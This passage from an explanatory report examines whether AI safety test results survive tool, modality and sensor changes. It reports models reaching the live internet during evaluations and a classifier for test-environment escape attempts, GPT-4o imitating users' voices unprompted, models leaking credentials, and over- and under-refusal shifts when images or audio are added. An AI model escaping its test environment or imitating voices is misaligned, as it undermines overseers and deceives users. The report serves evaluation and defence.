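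After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That protects outsiders, but the evaluations provide less evidence about how the models act on the live internet, where customers use them.

### Pinning, contract tests, replay and permissions

The simplest protection is to pin a tool, which means using one fixed version until someone has tested the next. This works well for software on a developer's own computers, but less well for a remote service, whose owner decides when to change it and may switch off the old version. The harness can at least store a copy of every schema and stop when one changes. In the clinic, this check would catch the new default if the schema listed it, but not if it was only in the tool's code.

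A contract test checks what the tool does. The clinic could run one every morning by calling create_message with no mode, using a test address, and confirming that the result is a draft and that nothing has left the outbox. Similar tests can fetch a record with a known weight to check the units, or request a patient who doesn't exist to check the error message. The tests don't use a language model, so they take little compute and give the same result each time. However, they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to check, and they don't detect a reworded tool description.

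Developers can test how the model reacts to new wording by replaying old tasks. They store the requests and the tools' outputs, give the model the new schema, and compare its calls with the earlier ones. Replay has the same weakness as it does with recorded car journeys, because the recording has no output for a call that the model didn't make before. Developers then need a simulated tool to continue.

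*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) suggests replaying one change for many users whose agents have stored different memories, and rescoring the tasks that each agent had solved before. This could reveal outdated memories that a fresh agent doesn't have. But rescoring only solved tasks exaggerates the damage, because an agent can fail some of them on a second try even if nothing has changed. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks will solve about 80 the first time, then fail about 16 of those 80 when it repeats them. Developers should therefore also rerun the solved tasks with the old interface, and attribute to the change only the additional failures that occur with the new one.

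None of these tests will find everything, so it also makes sense to limit what an untested tool can do. With staged permissions, a new or changed tool can at first only read. Later it may prepare drafts, then act with a person's approval, and finally act alone on low-risk tasks. If the clinic had withheld permission to send from create_message, the new default would have produced a visible error instead of ten wrong letters.

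The harness has to enforce such limits, because instructions in the prompt are easy to leave incomplete. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions for Haiku 4.5 was sensible but did not mention forms. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, since anything left off it is blocked by default. But it makes the agent less useful at first, and people who must approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

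Automatic checks can reduce that burden. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. In a clinic, a similar check could hold back only unusual messages. It would need retesting whenever a tool changes, because it too receives calls in a particular format.

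## Adding images, audio or video to a text model

Most tools return their results as text, which the model receives through its tokenizer. To handle images or audio, developers usually start with a trained language model and add an encoder, a second neural network that turns an image or audio clip into vectors, which are lists of numbers like the embeddings of text tokens. The language model then processes these vectors and the text embeddings as one sequence. If a photograph becomes 500 vectors and the user's question has 10 tokens, the sequence has 510 items. Developers then train the combined system on captioned images and on questions about images.

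*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers at first left the language model's parameters unchanged during this training. The results with images were limited, so later developers usually updated the language model too. Some newer models learn from several modalities (kinds of input and output, such as text, images and audio) from the start.

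### Two causes and how to separate them

Adding a modality can undermine safety results from text-only testing in two ways. The model never saw vectors like those from a photograph during its text refusal training, so it may treat a request differently when an image comes with it. The further training also changes the language model's parameters, which can weaken refusals even for text-only prompts.

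These effects are easier to separate than those of a new tokenizer, because the new model still accepts plain text. Developers can measure the effect of the training by giving the old and new models the same typed requests. They can measure the effect of the image by giving the new model those requests with and without an image.

Lee and colleagues took LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it on a standard collection of images and instructions that they had filtered to remove unsafe text and pictures. The share of harmful answers to text-only requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The model's language skills barely changed, so a developer who repeated only the capability tests would have missed this increase.

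The same model also refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Its refusal rate on these questions fell from 68.0% before the training to 19.6% afterwards. So part of the change was a general drop in refusals, which helped people with harmless questions.

Lee and colleagues tried two ways to repair the damage, and both had drawbacks. When they added safety examples with images to the training, harmful answers to requests with images fell from 96.2% to 3.1%, but harmful answers to typed requests fell only to 44.8%. Running the safety training afterwards brought both rates down to 0.7%. The model then refused 73.2% of the harmless questions, which they consider excessive, although the original model had refused nearly as many. Its average score on image questions also fell from 64.3% to 42.3%, mostly because its score on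 one of the three tests dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score far higher than 2.0%, which suggests that the model was refusing or answering in the wrong format more than that it had lost the ability to interpret images.

These are small models from 2024, so the 44-point rise isn't an estimate for current commercial models. But it shows why developers should repeat the old text-only tests after adding images, even if they also have new tests with images.

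### What a blank image does

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an image alone in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Each model received 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, first as text and then with a plain white image attached. None of the requests mentioned an image.

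| Model | Harmless requests refused, text only | Harmless, with blank image | Harmful requests refused, text only | Harmful, with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3% | 77.6% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 87.4% | 83.9% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% |

The blank image clearly shifted refusals in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven. Zhang and colleagues describe the shift with two quantities from signal detection theory. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

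separation: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A lower c means more refusals overall, and a higher d′ means the model is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures in the table give a c of about −0.5 for text and −1.2 with the image, while d′ falls from about 1.5 to 1.2. With the image, the model became a little worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, but the main change was that it refused more of both.

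This resembles the mammography systems, whose thresholds stopped suiting the new machines while their ranking largely held. A clinic can change the threshold on a mammography score, but a chat model has no such setting, and the closest substitute is the system prompt. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of audio models on harmless requests that sound harmful, found that system prompts stressing safety generally raised refusals and prompts stressing helpfulness tended to lower them. If a developer changes the system prompt to correct for images, refusals of typed requests would also shift, unless the software uses a different prompt when a user attaches an image.

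The picture's content seems to matter little to this effect. In most settings, ordinary photographs shifted refusals about as much as the blank image, while neutral text of the same length mostly did not. The shift also occurred when the image came after the request, when the model had already processed the request's words exactly as it would have without an image. The image therefore seems to have more effect on the model's decision to refuse than on how it reads the request.

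Zhang and colleagues present their result as a refutation of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), in which Li, Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text and not the image. The two studies agree more than that suggests. Both tested Qwen3-VL-8B with a blank image, and both found that it refused about 97% of harmful requests without the image and 98.5% with it. The model already refused nearly all of these requests as text, so the image could add few refusals. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in harmless requests that sound risky, which Li and colleagues did not test. Li and colleagues used ordinary harmless requests, and the model refused only 2.0% of them as text.

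The text seems to determine whether a model like this refuses in clear cases, while an image can change the outcome in borderline ones. That doesn't explain the behavior of less strict models, some of which refused far fewer plainly harmful requests when given a blank image.

### Reading the old tests aloud

OpenAI faced this problem with audio in 2024, when it released GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and audio. People could talk to it, but most existing safety tests were written as text. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reused these tests by having a speech program called Voice Engine read the requests aloud. GPT-4o replied in speech, and OpenAI scored a transcript of the reply with the classifier it already used for text.

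GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers on 95% of the tests when they were given as text and 93% when they were given as speech. It avoided needless refusals on 81% as text and 82% as speech. OpenAI concluded that refusal behavior carried over well from text to speech, which is a fair reading. The two-point gap in unsafe answers may be chance, but if it is real, unsafe answers were 40% more common in speech (7% against 5%).

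The method tested whether GPT-4o responds to spoken words as it does to the same words in text. OpenAI acknowledged three limits. Equations and code don't work well when read aloud, so it avoided such tests or reworded them. Synthetic speech also lacks much of what real callers produce, including changes of tone, background noise and several people talking at once. Because OpenAI scored a transcript, a reply with the right words would pass even if it was in the wrong voice or contained strange noises.

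OpenAI tested accents separately, using 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries. Safety behaviour didn't vary between voices, and performance on knowledge and common-sense questions was only marginally worse than with OpenAI's preset voices. The test provides little evidence about regional accents in other languages.

OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened with poor-quality audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions. More than 100 outside testers tried the model in four phases, the last of which used live conversation in the real phone app.

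Much of the other evidence came from text alone. GPT-4o beat its predecessor on 21 of 22 medical tests, but OpenAI cautioned that nobody yet knew whether those scores would carry over to speech. A model can mishear a drug name that a patient says aloud, a risk that typed questions don't have. Most of the tests for dangerous capabilities also used text. Persuasion was tested in both text and voice, and the voice version scored as low risk while the text version just reached medium.

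### Hazards with no text version

Speech output can cause harms that a transcript wouldn't show. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began imitating the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI had no existing test for this, so it built new ones.

| Hazard | Desired behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a voice | Use only the preset voices | A separate classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct |
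| Identifying a speaker by voice | Refuse, but still name the source of a famous quotation | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, correct answers from 70% to 83% |
| Inferring traits from a voice | Refuse to judge intelligence, for example, and hedge about accent | Correct responses rose from 60% to 84% |

The earlier figures in the last two rows come from an early version of GPT-4o. Comparing them with the later figures shows how much OpenAI's extra training helped, since there was no previous voice product whose results had to be preserved. The voice classifier runs while GPT-4o is speaking and ends the conversation if it detects the wrong voice. OpenAI acknowledges that this cuts off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

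Adding audio also changed some existing risks. Violent or erotic words may affect people more when heard than when read, so OpenAI restricted such speech by checking transcripts of what users said. It also updated its copyright filters to block music and, for the first limited release, instructed the model not to sing.

### When the voice matters more than the words

Two years later, *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safeguards carry over from text to speech in eight versions of leading audio models, using a much larger set covering 22 tasks in English and Chinese. As in OpenAI's tests, refusals of harmful requests mostly carried over. Every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of harmful requests without adversarial wording. Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of clean spoken requests, compared with 82.5% of typed English ones.

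The results for protecting secrets were different. Wang and colleagues gave the models account numbers, passwords and similar details, and counted how often a model repeated or saved them on request. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 23.9% of cases with text input, 77.7% with clean speech, and 81.2% with varied voices and background sounds. People may disagree about whether an assistant should refuse to repeat a number the user has just given it, but its behavior shouldn't depend this much on whether the user types or speaks.

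Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that text safeguards for credentials don't transfer reliably to speech. That is true of the two Gemini models. The open models had little protection even in text, where they leaked 67% to 82% of the secrets, and they leaked slightly fewer in speech.

The larger failures came from requests with harmless words. In one task, a speaker with a child's voice asks how to use a power drill to make holes in a wall. The model should answer an adult, but tell a child that an adult needs to help. GPT-4o-Audio answered every child directly. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but acknowledged the child in only 49.3% of cases. When the researchers gave text models the same request with a note that the speaker was a child, the best of them responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

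The models' instructions included a reminder that voice and background might matter, so results could be worse in ordinary use. Synthetic speech is unlikely to explain the results, because replacing it with human recordings changed average scores by only about three points in the four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two. When they asked the strongest models directly who was speaking, the models usually identified the child or other cue correctly, but didn't use it in their answers.

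Reading old text tests aloud could not reveal this, because the transcript of the drill question is harmless. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to be cautious about inferring personal traits from voices. That caution conflicts with treating children differently, which requires an assistant to make some judgement about age.

### Harmful answers across combinations

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of modalities. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, using text, images, video, speech and combinations of these, and tested 11 models that accept all four kinds of input.

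Pan and colleagues count harmful answers only among requests that the model understood, which makes the comparison fairer. Suppose a model understands 50 of 100 harmful pictures and gives harmful answers to 20 of those 50. Its raw rate is 20%, but its rate among the pictures it understood is 40%. If its vision improves so that it understands all 100, the raw rate doubles to 40% even though its safeguards are no weaker.

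| Model | One kind of input | Text with image, video or audio | Text with audio and image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

Of these five models, VITA-1.5 had the lowest rate of harmful answers with a single kind of input, but more than a third of its answers to combinations were harmful. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as its predecessor with one kind of input, but with combinations its rate of harmful answers was more than twice its predecessor's. A team that upgraded to Gemini 3 Pro and repeated only the tests with one kind of input would have missed this increase.

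Other studies also find that the direction of the gap depends on the model. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi4 gave more toxic responses to spoken requests and Qwen2 gave more toxic responses to typed ones, though the differences were small. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, gave generic refusals more often to text-only prompts than to prompts with images. Fewer generic refusals don't by themselves show that a model is more dangerous with images, because it can give a harmless answer without refusing.

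### How far safety training carries over

Pan and colleagues also gave MiniCPM-o 2.6, one of the weaker models, extra safety training and tested it in four formats. Two of the training sets contained only text, two contained images and text, and none contained sound. The figures show harmful answers among the requests the model understood.

| Extra safety training | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
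|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Pan and colleagues emphasise that each training set helped most in its own format, and that even the best results left at least a fifth of the answers harmful when image, speech and text came together. But the table is also good evidence of transfer. Training on text alone cut harmful answers in every other format, and training on images cut those to speech by about two-thirds. (The training sets differ in content and method too, so images may not be the only reason that the last two rows are better.)

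They then converted some of the training examples into the formats used in the tests. This improved only slightly on the original examples, though it should have helped a great deal if safety training worked only in its own format.

Two further studies found transfer to a modality missing from training. *SafeNexus* (2026) reduced harmful answers to requests with video without training on any video. *OmniGuard* (2025) trained a guard model, a kind of safety classifier, on three of four modalities (text, images, video and audio) and tested it on the fourth. It reports strong transfer in all four cases. Leaving out text made the model worse at judging speech, as one would expect if it recognises the same harmful content in both. However, a chat model has to refuse harmful requests as well as recognise them.

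Lee and colleagues got less encouraging results with a different small model that had already been trained on images. After they gave it safety training with text alone, its rate of harmful answers fell from 64.7% to 40.9% for typed requests, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% for requests with images.

Partial transfer makes sense if images and text share one mechanism for refusal that text activates more reliably. Li and colleagues looked for such a mechanism in ten models and found between 48 and 130 neurons (the network's individual units) in each that contributed strongly to refusing harmful text. Switching these neurons off lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points, and also lowered them when images were present. The same search for neurons that respond to harmful images found at most nine per model, and switching those off had no consistent effect.

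Their behavioural tests fit this explanation. The models refused between 10% and 93% of requests when only a picture conveyed the harm, and between 62% and 100% when the picture contained the harmful request as written words. The gap also appeared in models trained on images and text together from the start, so adding vision later is probably not the whole cause. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) had given a similar diagnosis, that the internal representations of images do not match those of text closely enough in the layers where refusal begins.

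### Safety by modality in current system cards

Developers now report some safety results separately for images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on disallowed requests that combine text and pictures. Astra generally gave safe responses more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but that difference was not statistically significant. This comparison helps a customer decide whether to upgrade. To learn whether adding a picture makes Astra less safe, the customer would also need Astra's results on the same requests written as plain text.

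According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, the model takes text and images and produces only text, so it can't imitate a voice unless somebody connects it to a speech program. OpenAI publishes separate safety documents for products that produce other kinds of output. One of these, *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, describes a monitor that checks the user's text and pictures, then checks the finished image before the user sees it.

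Google also has separate documents for its audio and image models, listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Converting text prompts to speech is still common. Google DeepMind (2026) notes in its card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a voice model, that a benchmark's original text prompts had been turned into audio using the benchmark's own method. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* lists problems with live translation that text tests wouldn't reveal, such as voices that change gender and difficulty with non-native accents.

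For its general models, Google reports text and image safety separately, but only as changes from an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives +0.10% for text and −0.33% for images. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives −3.1% for text and −2.3% for images, and has no line for audio or video. If the Flash figures are falls in the rate of unsafe answers, the rate might have gone from 5% to 1.9% for text and from 20% to 17.7% for images, or images might have been safer than text in both models. A hospital that tested Gemini on typed questions and now wants to accept photographs of rashes can't tell from these figures whether the photographs would make it less safe, or by how much.

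## How to test whether old results still hold

A hospital that tested a model on typed questions and now wants it to accept photographs can give it the same cases in both forms and compare the answers. Paired tests like this also work for a new slide scanner, a reworded tool schema or a revised file format. They are one step in a sequence that starts with the checks that take the least effort.

| Step | Result that stops the sequence |
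|---|---|
| 1. Describe the change | The records don't show which cases went through which input path |
| 2. Predict which evidence it touches | A safeguard depends on something the change removes, and nothing replaces it |
| 3. Compare paired outputs | The outputs are identical after a known re-encoding, so no further testing is needed |
| 4. Test against known outcomes where the outputs differ | The model ranks cases clearly worse than before, which a new threshold can't repair |
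| 5. Reset thresholds | No threshold keeps both missed cases and false alarms within their limits on fresh cases |
| 6. Run silently | The recall rate, or a similar rate, falls outside the range the team set in advance |
| 7. Monitor | A rate jumps, or the input path changes again |

At every step except step 3, stopping means keeping the old input path, or switching the system off if that path is gone, until someone fixes the problem. Some updates can't be undone, so it helps to update one machine before the others.

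The description of the change should cover version numbers, settings and the date it took effect on each device. The team should then write down its predictions before testing. For an update that sharpens mammograms, the team might predict that the model will rank women as well as before but recall more of them. If the ranking also gets worse, the team has misunderstood the change and should revisit the description before adjusting the threshold.

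### What paired outputs can show

Step 3 needs no diagnoses. The team passes the same cases through both input paths and counts how often the decisions differ. This share, the discordance, limits how much the error rate can have changed. Let e be 1 when the old system is wrong about a case and 0 when it is right, and let e′ be the same for the new system. Then

|mean(e′) − mean(e)| = |mean(e′ − e)| ≤ mean(|e′ − e|) ≤ discordance

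The last step holds because one system can be right and the other wrong only if their decisions differ.

In the pathology comparison, 3 of 50 samples changed risk group, so the error rate on those samples can't have changed by more than 6 points in either direction. For future patients the limit is much looser, at about 17 points, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of samples that change group extends to about 17%.

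The limit applies to each group of cases separately, and overall discordance can be low even when discordance within one group is high. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening, 8 have cancer, and a new machine changes the decision for 4 women. The overall discordance is 0.4%, but if all 4 have cancer, sensitivity may have fallen by 50 percentage points. The team therefore has to know which cases are positive and calculate discordance among them.

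If the old path's outputs vary between runs, the team should also run it twice on some cases to measure how much the outputs differ when nothing has changed.

### Known outcomes where the paths differ

When the discordance is too high to show whether the old results still hold, an expert has to determine which path was right. The expert can skip the cases on which the two paths agree, since these add equally to both error counts. With 6% discordance, that leaves about 60 of 1,000 slides to review. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this approach in a method for approving model updates.

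*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) points out a limit to this saving. The discordant cases show how much each subgroup's rate has changed, but not how large the gap between subgroups is. That gap also depends on the cases where the systems agree, because both may be wrong about the same patients.

The standard test for discordant cases is McNemar's, from 1947. Let b be the number of cases that only the old path got right and c the number that only the new path got right. If the change made no difference overall, each discordant case is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test measures how lopsided the split is:

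z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to arise by chance. People often use an exact version for small numbers, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, but it is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test gave false alarms only 2.0% of the time on average, so it misses real differences. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split from the one-sided result before doubling it. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies the same paired table to language models, comparing a baseline with an optimised version.

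McNemar's test checks for evidence of a difference, and a small study often provides none. Even if the new scanner were wrong about all three samples that changed group, the mid-p value would be 0.125, which is not significant. Concluding from this that the scanners are equivalent would be a bad mistake.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new system is unacceptably worse, and requires evidence to reject that assumption (*Beyond Point Estimates*, 2026). The team first sets a margin, the largest loss in performance it will accept. The new system passes if the upper 95% limit on the loss is below that margin.

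The two tests can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a laboratory scans 252 slides from patients known to have cancer, the results from the two scanners differ on 15 of them, and the margin is 5 percentage points of sensitivity.

| Cancers only the old scanner caught | Cancers only the new scanner caught | Loss of sensitivity | Upper 95% limit on the loss | McNemar's test (mid-p) | Within the margin? |
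|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0.4 points | 3.4 points | 0.80 | Yes |
| 11 | 4 | 2.8 points | 5.8 points | 0.08 | No |
| 12 | 3 | 3.6 points | 6.6 points | 0.02 | No |

In the middle row, the difference is not significant by McNemar's test, but the loss could still be larger than the laboratory said it would accept. With ten times as many slides, if the old scanner caught 100 cancers that the new one missed and the new one caught 60 that the old one missed, the difference would be highly significant, but the upper limit on the loss would be 2.6 points, well within the margin.

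In a programme that screens 100,000 women with 8 cancers per 1,000, a margin of 5 percentage points in sensitivity allows the system to miss 40 more cancers. Small losses can also add up over several updates, so each new version needs comparing with the original system as well as the previous one.

### How many cases

Each positive case adds −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between the paths. If the true difference is zero, the variance of that contribution equals the discordance. This gives the number of positive cases needed for a 90% chance of passing, with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%:

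n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × discordance / margin²

With 6% discordance and a 5-point margin, the test needs about 252 cancers. A laboratory can rescan that many known cancers from its archive. At 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, a screening programme that waits for new cancers needs about 31,500 screens, and each woman would need images from both machines.

An unpaired comparison, with different women on each machine, replaces the discordance with 2p(1 − p), where p is the sensitivity. At 90% sensitivity this is 0.18, and the test needs about 757 positive cases in each group, or about 95,000 screens per machine.

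*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the same two variances to plan tests of language models, and notes that the paired variance depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is. It also warns that such figures are lower bounds because they assume no true loss. If the new scanner lost 2 points of sensitivity, the laboratory would need about 700 positive slides to show that the loss was under 5 points.

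Studies calculate sample size in slightly different ways. For a paired trial of prostate ultrasound against MRI, *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* assumed 10% discordance, a 5-point margin and an 80% chance of success. The formula above, with 0.84 in place of 1.28, gives 314 patients, compared with 350 by the researchers' method.

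*Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* reports a planned sample of 112 malignant cases, based on 90% sensitivity and a 10-point margin. The formula for unpaired studies gives the same number, but this study was paired, so the sample may have been larger than necessary. Because the researchers expected 30% of their patients to have cancer, they needed only 373 patients in total.

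The team rarely knows the discordance before testing starts. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a range for it among people with the disease, from the difference between the two sensitivities up to the discordance that two tests with unrelated errors would produce. If both paths have 90% sensitivity, the range is 0 to 18%, and a short pilot narrows it.

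All these numbers are calculated for independent cases. A model's results on several slides from one patient tend to be correlated, so those slides provide less evidence than the same number of slides from different patients. *Beyond Point Estimates* adapts the non-inferiority test for such clusters.

### New thresholds, silent running and monitoring

If the new path mainly shifts the scores, the team can reset the threshold, as Kheiron did for each software version in Aberdeen. It should choose the new threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. Moving the threshold also changes which cases are discordant, so the team has to repeat steps 3 and 4.

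The next step is a silent run, in which the system processes live cases but nobody acts on its outputs. Archived cases may come from older equipment or different patients, and someone has usually cleaned up the files. A silent run tests the system on current patients and through the real software, which may fail to correct an offset or may drop the first page of a prompt. Google's silent trial in London revealed high recall rates within about two weeks.

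If a cancer-screening system recalls 5% of women, 2,000 screens are enough to estimate the recall rate to within about one percentage point. But only about 16 of the 2,000 women will have cancer, which is far too few to measure sensitivity. A silent trial, in which the system runs but nobody acts on its outputs, also can't show how staff will react to them. If the system is an agent whose tool calls aren't executed, the trial can't show how it handles the results either.

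Where both paths can run at once, the silent run is another paired test. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a trial stage in which an old and a new model score the same live cases before the new one takes over. With 600 labelled cases, the trial can detect a difference in accuracy of 1.7 points if exactly one model is right on 5% of cases, and 3.4 points if this happens on 20%. Detecting a 1-point difference takes thousands of cases. These figures assume a loose false-alarm rate of about 16%, and using the usual 5% would roughly double the number of cases needed. The experiments didn't record how often the models disagreed, so the sensitivity of the actual comparisons is unknown. Logging the disagreements takes almost no effort and avoids this problem.

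After the system goes live, the team should track its rates separately for each device and software version.

Monitoring suits slow changes better than sudden ones. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, studies models that stay fixed while their inputs drift, as when gas sensors age. Drift does the most harm when it moves the inputs in a direction that changes the model's score steeply, so a large drift in another direction may be harmless. Landers estimated the likely direction before deployment and trained a model to react less to it, which worked better than choosing directions at random. But Landers assumes that the inputs move along a continuous path. Replacing a sensor makes them jump, so a team with a good drift monitor still has to start the sequence again after a replacement.

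### Rare failures

Some failures are too rare for any of these tests to catch. If a system fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a team that sees no failures in n trials can say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A hypothetical clinic that tested 200 draft letters and found none addressed to the wrong patient could claim only that the rate was probably below 1.5%. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a team needs about 30,000 trials without one.

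The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand video frames from one foggy drive are closer to one trial than to 10,000, and 30,000 drives in sunshine provide very little evidence of how the system performs in fog.

Few teams can run 30,000 new trials after every change, so they will want to count some of the old ones. A power prior does this by multiplying the old results by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding the new ones. Starting from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the estimated mean failure rate is

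(1 + weight × old failures + new failures) / (2 + weight × old trials + new trials)

Suppose a system failed once in 1,000 trials with the old sensor and hasn't failed in 100 trials with the new one. The last column shows what the estimate would be if the system had failed three times in those 100.

| Weight on the old trials | Mean failure rate, no new failures | Upper 95% limit, no new failures | Mean failure rate, three new failures |
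|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% | 0.43% | 0.45% |
| 0.1 | 0.54% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.98% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The weight given to the old trials affects the estimate more than the new results do. Three failures in 100 new trials is thirty times the old failure rate, but a team that counts the old trials in full would still estimate a rate below 0.5%. A hundred trials are too few to show what the weight should be, so the team has to choose it from what it knows about the change. Old results should get full weight after an exact re-encoding that the software correctly reverses. A weight near zero is safer when testing whether the system can detect pedestrians with a new camera. The team should choose the weight before it sees the new results, and also report an estimate that leaves out the old trials.

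### Estimates without known outcomes

Collecting confirmed outcomes is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. One method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. If the average is 80%, about 80% of the answers may be right. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so researchers first have to correct the confidence scores using labelled cases from the old setting.

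*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that makes this correction separately for each class, such as each kind of skin lesion, and averages several confidence measures. MOVAL then applies the same correction to unlabelled cases from the new setting.

On three classification tasks, MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best earlier method. Its estimates of sensitivity were off by 15.84 points, enough to make a true sensitivity of 75% look like 91%. Two of the three tasks used small everyday photographs with artificial damage, so the errors on medical images alone may differ. Accuracy is easier to estimate than sensitivity but less useful in screening, because a system that never flags anyone is still correct for 99.2% of women.

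Li and colleagues also tested MOVAL on models that outline organs and lesions in MRI scans. The figures are average errors in the estimated Dice score, which measures overlap.

| Task | Simulated changes | Real new scanners or sites |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Prostate | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Brain lesions | 2.1 points | 25.5 points |

The method did well on real scanners in two tasks but failed badly in the third, which involved brain lesions. Someone who had tested it only on simulated changes would have expected the brain-lesion estimates to be among the best. The main reason not to rely on these estimates alone is that a hospital can't tell in advance whether the method will work for its task.

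These estimates depend on confidence and correctness being related in the same way as before the change. Li and colleagues also ask users to make sure the patients are similar and experts label cases the same way, and they say the method works best when the disease is about as common as before. Suppose a new scanner blurs small tumours until they look exactly like healthy tissue. The model will confidently call them healthy, so its average confidence will stay high and the estimate will barely change. No correction learned on the old scanner can reveal these errors. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem: if the shift could be of any kind, unlabelled inputs can't certify how a method performs on each class, so someone has to label a sample.

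Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample when the change is severe, and a manual review when the estimated performance is too low or the confidence measures disagree. But an estimate that is 25 points too high won't set off the low-performance trigger. The tool therefore seems most useful as a warning to stop when its estimate is low, because a high estimate is a poor reason to go ahead.

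A second model can help check whether old results still hold, since it may not share the first one's mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, note that a shift in the data amplifies a model's biases, which weakens estimates based only on its outputs. They combine the model's predictions with a foundation model's and measure how closely the first model agrees with the combined predictions. This should help unless the new sensor causes both models to make the same mistakes.

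### Simulated changes of settings

A team can also alter old images to imitate the new equipment. Because the outcomes for those images are already known, the team can compare the AI system's performance on the original and altered versions before the equipment arrives.

Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a publicly available model that finds lung nodules in CT scans. The test used 21 scans containing 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. Soliman added noise to imitate lower X-ray doses, and averaged neighbouring slices to imitate thicker ones.

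| Condition | Nodules found | Sensitivity |
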